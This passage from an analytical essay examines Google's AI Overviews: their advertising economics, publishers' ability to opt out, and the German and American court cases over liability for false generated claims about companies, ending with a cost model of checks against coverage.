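The evidence for Google's side of that contrast is weak. Only 164 of the 7,583 pages with an overview, or 2.2%, had any Google advertisement, and 39 had one above the overview. Trending searches are mostly about sport and news, which few advertisers pay for. The study didn't compare the same searches with and without an overview, so it can't show that Google's advertising income was unaffected. A better test would use searches such as "running shoes" and count both the advertisements and the clicks on them.

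In its accounts, Google partly blamed AI Mode for slower growth in its search revenue in 2026, which suggests that generated answers do cost it money. It had begun testing advertisements in AI Mode in May 2025. Placing them is harder in a conversation than on a page of links. If someone asks which pushchair is safest and the reply includes a paid suggestion, they have to work out which sentences are advice. Clear labels help, but the answer may also criticise a product whose seller is paying to appear beside it.

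If an AI Mode conversation earns less than a page of links, Google has a financial reason to withhold AI answers when people are searching for something to buy. Competition from other chatbots gives it a reason to provide them anyway, and neither reason depends on whether the answers would be right.

Xu and colleagues worry that accuracy could suffer in the longer term. If publishers earn less, they may produce fewer of the carefully researched pages that the best overviews now draw on. Google would then have to rely more on posts by ordinary users, and its answers would get worse. Nobody has yet shown this happening, and it would be slow and hard to separate from the news business's other troubles. The worry is reasonable, though, because publishers have to pay for research whether or not anyone visits their pages.

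### Letting publishers refuse

When Xu and colleagues collected their data in March and April 2026, publishers who wanted to keep their pages out of overviews had to use general instructions to search engines, which told Google not to index a page or not to show an extract from it. These instructions also affected the page's place or appearance in ordinary results, so a publisher trying to avoid losing visitors to overviews risked losing visitors who came from those results.

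Competition regulators have focused on whether publishers can keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without leaving Search. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was using publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers could refuse without losing access to Search. In January 2026 Britain's CMA proposed that publishers should be able to opt out of generated answers and still appear in ordinary results. Google now lets site owners make that choice in Search Console. American judges in the antitrust cases against Google have also acknowledged the harm to publishers.

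A right to refuse does little for a publisher whose pages are easy to replace. If one recipe site withdraws its instructions for boiling an egg, Google can use another site's, and the first site gains nothing because the overview still appears. Newspapers with exclusive reports are in a stronger position. Publishers could also gain by acting together. The 100 websites that overviews cited most supplied 57.1% of all citations, so a joint withdrawal by even part of that group would be noticeable. However, the group includes YouTube and Wikipedia, which are unlikely to join.

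Publishers' withdrawal could make overviews more or less accurate. Overviews would get worse if the most careful publishers left first and Google kept answering from the remaining sources. If Google instead stopped showing overviews where it had lost good sources, people would see fewer of them and go back to the links. The threat of withdrawal could also lead Google to pay for content or make its links more prominent, two of the remedies that Xu and colleagues suggest.

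### Whose statement is an overview?

Courts in Germany have had to decide whether an overview is a search result or Google's own statement. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about two publishing companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the claims appeared when someone searched for the name of a company's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam, such as hidden subscriptions and frequent changes of name, and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different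 business, didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't deal with the complaint at that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

German law treats an ordinary search engine leniently. As Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, explains, a company that only displays links to other people's pages is an indirect contributor to any harm, and becomes liable once someone has told it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable, for these reasons:

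- The overview summarised and judged the results in its own words and under its own headings. It also made claims that none of the linked pages contained, which the court considered the more important point.
- Google chose to offer the system and is the only party able to influence its algorithms. It could have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone.
- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they don't need overviews, because the links already do that job.
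- The publishers had nobody else to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

Google argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes complete sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court also pointed out that the overview would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

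Google's advice to double-check may help a careful reader, but the court did not accept it as a defence against the person harmed, who cannot control whether readers follow it. The finding that people click on cited sources in 1% of visits supports the court's view that readers seldom see a need to check.

A court in Berlin came to the opposite conclusion within days. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes a case brought by a perfume company. When people searched for imitations of its fragrances, the overview gave brand names and linked to shops selling cheaper alternatives. The court called the overview a "new search result format" and found no trademark infringement. It held that Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers' content. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* adds that, in the court's view, people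 understand overviews as summaries of other websites.

The facts of the two cases explain some of the disagreement. The shops in the Berlin case did offer the imitations, so the overview repeated information from their pages. In Munich, the damaging claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The law firm SKW Schwarz reads the Munich ruling as strictest where the text goes beyond summary and adds its own content. On that reading, groundedness matters legally, because a claim that the cited page supports is safer for Google than one the system made up.

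Legal responsibility for the glue recipe and the advice to eat rocks is still uncertain. Both came from real pages, which makes them more like the Berlin case, but the overviews rewrote them in a neutral style and presented them as advice, which makes them more like the Munich case. The courts also disagree about what an ordinary reader takes an overview to be, and knowing more about the sources won't resolve that.

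Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability and lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but doesn't mention the Berlin decision. "Convergence" is too strong a word while that ruling stands. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has announced an appeal against the Munich judgment. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google responded publicly that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate, which may well be true but doesn't help a company when the overview about it is wrong.

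### Lawsuits in the United States

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers because of the claim. Like the German publishers, it accuses Google of linking it to wrongdoing it had no part in.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 because its chatbots and models, starting with Bard, had falsely accused him of serious crimes. Some of the accusations cited news articles that didn't exist. Google said most of the complaint concerned errors in Bard that it had addressed in 2023. Starbuck's case is about responsibility for a chatbot that people chose to open, while Wolf River's is about an answer that Google placed above its search results.

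Section 230, a 1996 law, gives American websites broad immunity for "information provided by another information content provider". If a stranger posts a lie on a forum, the injured person can sue the stranger but usually not the forum. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A system that writes a new sentence seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it. ORF Middle East, discussing the German ruling, writes that this kind of protection assumes the company is not the author.

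Google's argument is stronger when an overview closely repeats a page, because someone else provided that information. It is weak when the system combines two pages into a claim that appears in neither. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023 that AI-generated text might fall outside the immunity, but remarks at a hearing are not binding.

Google could still win a case without the immunity. In the United States, a private company that sues generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent, and a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A model has no knowledge in the ordinary sense, so such cases are likely to depend on what Google's staff knew and did after a complaint. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned its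 user that it could be wrong. The Munich court gave much less weight to what readers ought to know about AI.

Live Science's opinion piece *Free speech in the age of AI* recommends that American courts adopt the Munich distinction, with broad protection for pointing to sources and a duty of care for writing an answer. This is attractive because it ties responsibility to what the system does, whatever the product is called, but it would be hard to apply to an overview in which four sentences paraphrase a page and the fifth adds something new.

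### Better answers or fewer answers

Liability makes errors more expensive, and Google can respond by making fewer of them or by answering less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overview about a small company is worth 1 cent to Google, that one in 100,000 such overviews defames the company, and that each case costs Google $5,000. The expected cost is then 5 cents per overview, so Google would do better not to show one. The table shows how this changes if Google can check an overview for 0.2 cents.

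| What Google does | Expected legal cost | Cost of the check | Total | Worth showing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 cents | None | 5 cents | No |
| A check that catches half the errors | 2.5 cents | 0.2 cents | 2.7 cents | No |
| A check that catches 90% of the errors | 0.5 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.7 cents | Yes |

Liability therefore improves accuracy only if a good enough check is affordable. Otherwise it reduces coverage. The Munich court thought that comparing an overview with its sources was feasible, and it probably was feasible in that case, since the first cited page didn't mention the publishers. The court also noted that Google had argued, but not shown, that liability would make AI in search impossible.

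The changes to the publishers' overviews offer a little evidence that complaints can improve answers. By the time of the judgment, Google still showed overviews for searches combining the company's name with "scam", but they were different, and some expressly warned people not to confuse the company with the dubious business. SKW Schwarz notes that the court still did not consider it enough to switch off one answer, because the system could generate something similar at any time. This puts pressure on Google to fix the cause of the confusion, which would also help companies that never complain.

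However, fixing one overview after a lawyer's letter is much easier than preventing the error everywhere. Techdirt suggests that Google could withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if it loses on appeal. Search would still work without them, so Google would lose less by withdrawing AI answers than a company that sells only a chatbot.

The Munich court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. A duty that starts with a complaint would cost Google less and keep more answers available, but the first people to see a false claim would have no protection. The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. That protects honest companies whose cases take some work to verify, but it also lets fraudsters challenge accurate warnings. Google might then remove a true overview because removing it costs less than investigating.

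Defamation law also covers only some of the errors that matter, those that harm the reputation of a person or company. It would not have covered the overview that left out how to tell an edible mushroom from a deadly one, because nobody's reputation was at stake. Someone poisoned by following such advice would need a different kind of claim and would have to prove that the overview caused the injury. If defamation were the only legal risk, Google would have the most reason to check its answers about businesses and no new reason to check those about mushrooms.
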